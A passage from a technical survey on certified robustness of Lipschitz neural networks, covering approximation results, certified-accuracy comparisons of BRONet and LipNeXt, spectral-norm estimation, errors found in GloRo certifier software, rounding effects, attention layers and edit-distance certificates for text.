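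Wherever the layer is linear, it scales each direction by a factor between −1 and 1. Murari and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any real-valued 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. A version that also uses sorting needs a width of only d + 3.

Both theorems are about a single score, which is enough for two labels. Brau and colleagues report that the same question is open for vectors of scores. Approximating each of K scores separately doesn't answer it, because K functions with Lipschitz constant 1 can form a vector with an ℓ2 constant of √K, or about 3.2 for ten labels. Separate approximations of the distance scores would still give certificates, but the bound that uses one constant per score would certify only about half the distance to the boundary.

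### Certified accuracy

The table compares Lai and colleagues' BRONet with LipNeXt. All radii are in ℓ2, and 0.141 and 0.424 are the standard values 36/255 and 108/255. "Generated" means that the training data included images generated by a diffusion model.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
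| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, generated | BRONet | 68 million | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
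| CIFAR-100, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet, generated | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | Not given |

When LipNeXt was trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging it raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 0.424. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset. An older network with 136 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 49.0% at that radius, higher than any network in the table trained without generated images, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.6%.

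On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter LipNeXt for a radius of 1. It classified 41.0% of undisturbed images correctly and certified 22.4% at that radius, while an earlier Lipschitz network certified 14.2%. Randomised smoothing still does better at intermediate radii. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, which is more than this LipNeXt classifies correctly even when the images are undisturbed. However, LipNeXt needs only one run per image.

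Scaling tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes suggest that width helps more than depth. With 32 layers, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but required about 16 times as many parameters. At a fixed width, going from 32 to 128 layers raised this accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

The highest accuracy under attack comes from networks without certificates. The strongest CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues kept the correct label on about 74% of test images when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because it bounds the attack in the ℓ∞ norm rather than ℓ2. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover every such attack, and a disturbance of ℓ2 length 0.141 can change one pixel value by far more than 8/255.

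### The effect of more training data

Adding four million generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at a radius of 0.141 and by 12 points at 0.424. On CIFAR-100, one million generated images added 8.9 points at 0.141. On ImageNet, which has far more real photographs, two million added 3.1 points. These gains are larger than most gains from changing the layer type. When Lai and colleagues compared seven layer types on CIFAR-10 with generated images, certified accuracy at 0.141 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

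Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. Four million extra images are more than six doublings, which would add over 30 points at that rate. Either the gain per doubling shrinks as the training set grows, or generated images help less than the images used in that measurement. The two results may also refer to different radii.

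Training on more data takes a lot of computation even without certificates. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their scaling law predicts that accuracy under attack has a limit of about 90%, and that getting close to it would take around 10³⁰ operations.

### When the computed constant is too small

The certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, so underestimating the constant makes the radius too large. Power iteration, a common way to compute the spectral norm of a matrix M, approaches the norm from below. It starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, and measures how much M stretches the result.

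The diagonal matrix M with entries 2 and 1 has spectral norm 2. Power iteration on MᵀM starting from (1, 1) gives the estimates 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997, and it stays below 2 however many steps are run. If the starting vector is (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 and the certified radius is twice as large as it should be.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm, and undoes the repeated squaring by taking roots. For the same matrix, the successive estimates are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. Stopping early overestimates the norm, so the certified radius is smaller than necessary but still valid.

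Tobler, Syeda and Murray use Gram iteration in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, where a program verifier checks the certifier's code. They also found serious errors in the software that Leino and colleagues had released for GloRo networks.

One error was in the rescaling step of power iteration and affected layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier to 98.45% accuracy on MNIST, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, leaving the labels and the true Lipschitz constant practically the same. But the software computed tiny constants and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so at most about 13% of the test set was robust at that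 radius.

A second error made the software certify any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius. These inputs are on the decision boundary, so their true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for them by gradient descent. A third error came from rounding a constant to zero.

Correcting these errors only slightly reduces the share of images certified on properly trained networks. On a GloRo network for MNIST, the verified certifier approved 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original software. But exact arithmetic took tens of hours for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Murray later reduced the calculation for the whole network to 19.5 seconds by using ordinary floating-point numbers and bounding the rounding error.

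Murray's certifier also allows for rounding when the network runs, by adding the largest possible rounding error to the lead that each label needs. On MNIST, this lowered certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.141, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%. Running the network at higher precision before deployment and measuring the actual rounding errors raised it to 27.52%. The bound on rounding errors is large for CIFAR-10 because its inputs are long vectors compared with the radius. Network size was not the main cause of the drop, since the same architecture lost less than one point on handwritten characters.

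If rounding or an approximate formula lets each layer of a 32-layer orthogonal network stretch vectors by 0.1%, the network's constant can reach 1.033, and radii that assume a constant of 1 are up to 3% too large. LipNeXt trains with bfloat16, a number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Murray's method excludes any layer for which the number of inputs times the format's relative rounding error is 1 or more. In bfloat16, that rules out layers with 256 or more inputs, and the largest LipNeXt is 5,792 channels wide. Certifying such a network would therefore require running it at higher precision or analyzing its rounding errors differently.

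### Attention and text

Most current language models and many image models use attention, which in its standard form has no global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products of tokens, so the same small change to one token can have a larger effect when the others are larger.

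The simplest attention layer has no Lipschitz constant that holds for every input sequence. For the sequence 0, s, −s, the first output is a weighted average of the three tokens, where each token's weight is proportional to e raised to the product of that token and the first token. The weights are equal, so the output is 0. If the first token increases slightly from 0, weight shifts from −s to s, and the output rises at a rate of 2s²/3 + 1/3. This rate is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

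Dot-product attention has a Lipschitz constant if the tokens cannot exceed a fixed size, but the constant may be too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues describe a version of attention that replaces the dot products with squared distances. This version has a Lipschitz constant, but the known bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every part of the network that lacks a constant, including the step that normalises each token, whose slope grows without limit as the differences between the token's entries shrink to zero. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

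Text also needs a different distance between inputs. Deleting the first letter of a sentence shifts every later letter by one place, so comparing the two versions position by position would give a large distance. The Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, is only 1 here.

The certificate requires only a distance between inputs and a limit on how fast the scores change with that distance, so the inputs need not be vectors. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* derives such a limit for each layer of a convolutional text classifier, using an extension of the Levenshtein distance to the layers' internal representations. One run of the network then gives a radius measured in edits. If the top label leads by 3.4 and each edit can reduce the lead by at most 2, the radius is 1.7. Because the number of edits is always whole, the certificate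 covers every text one edit away.
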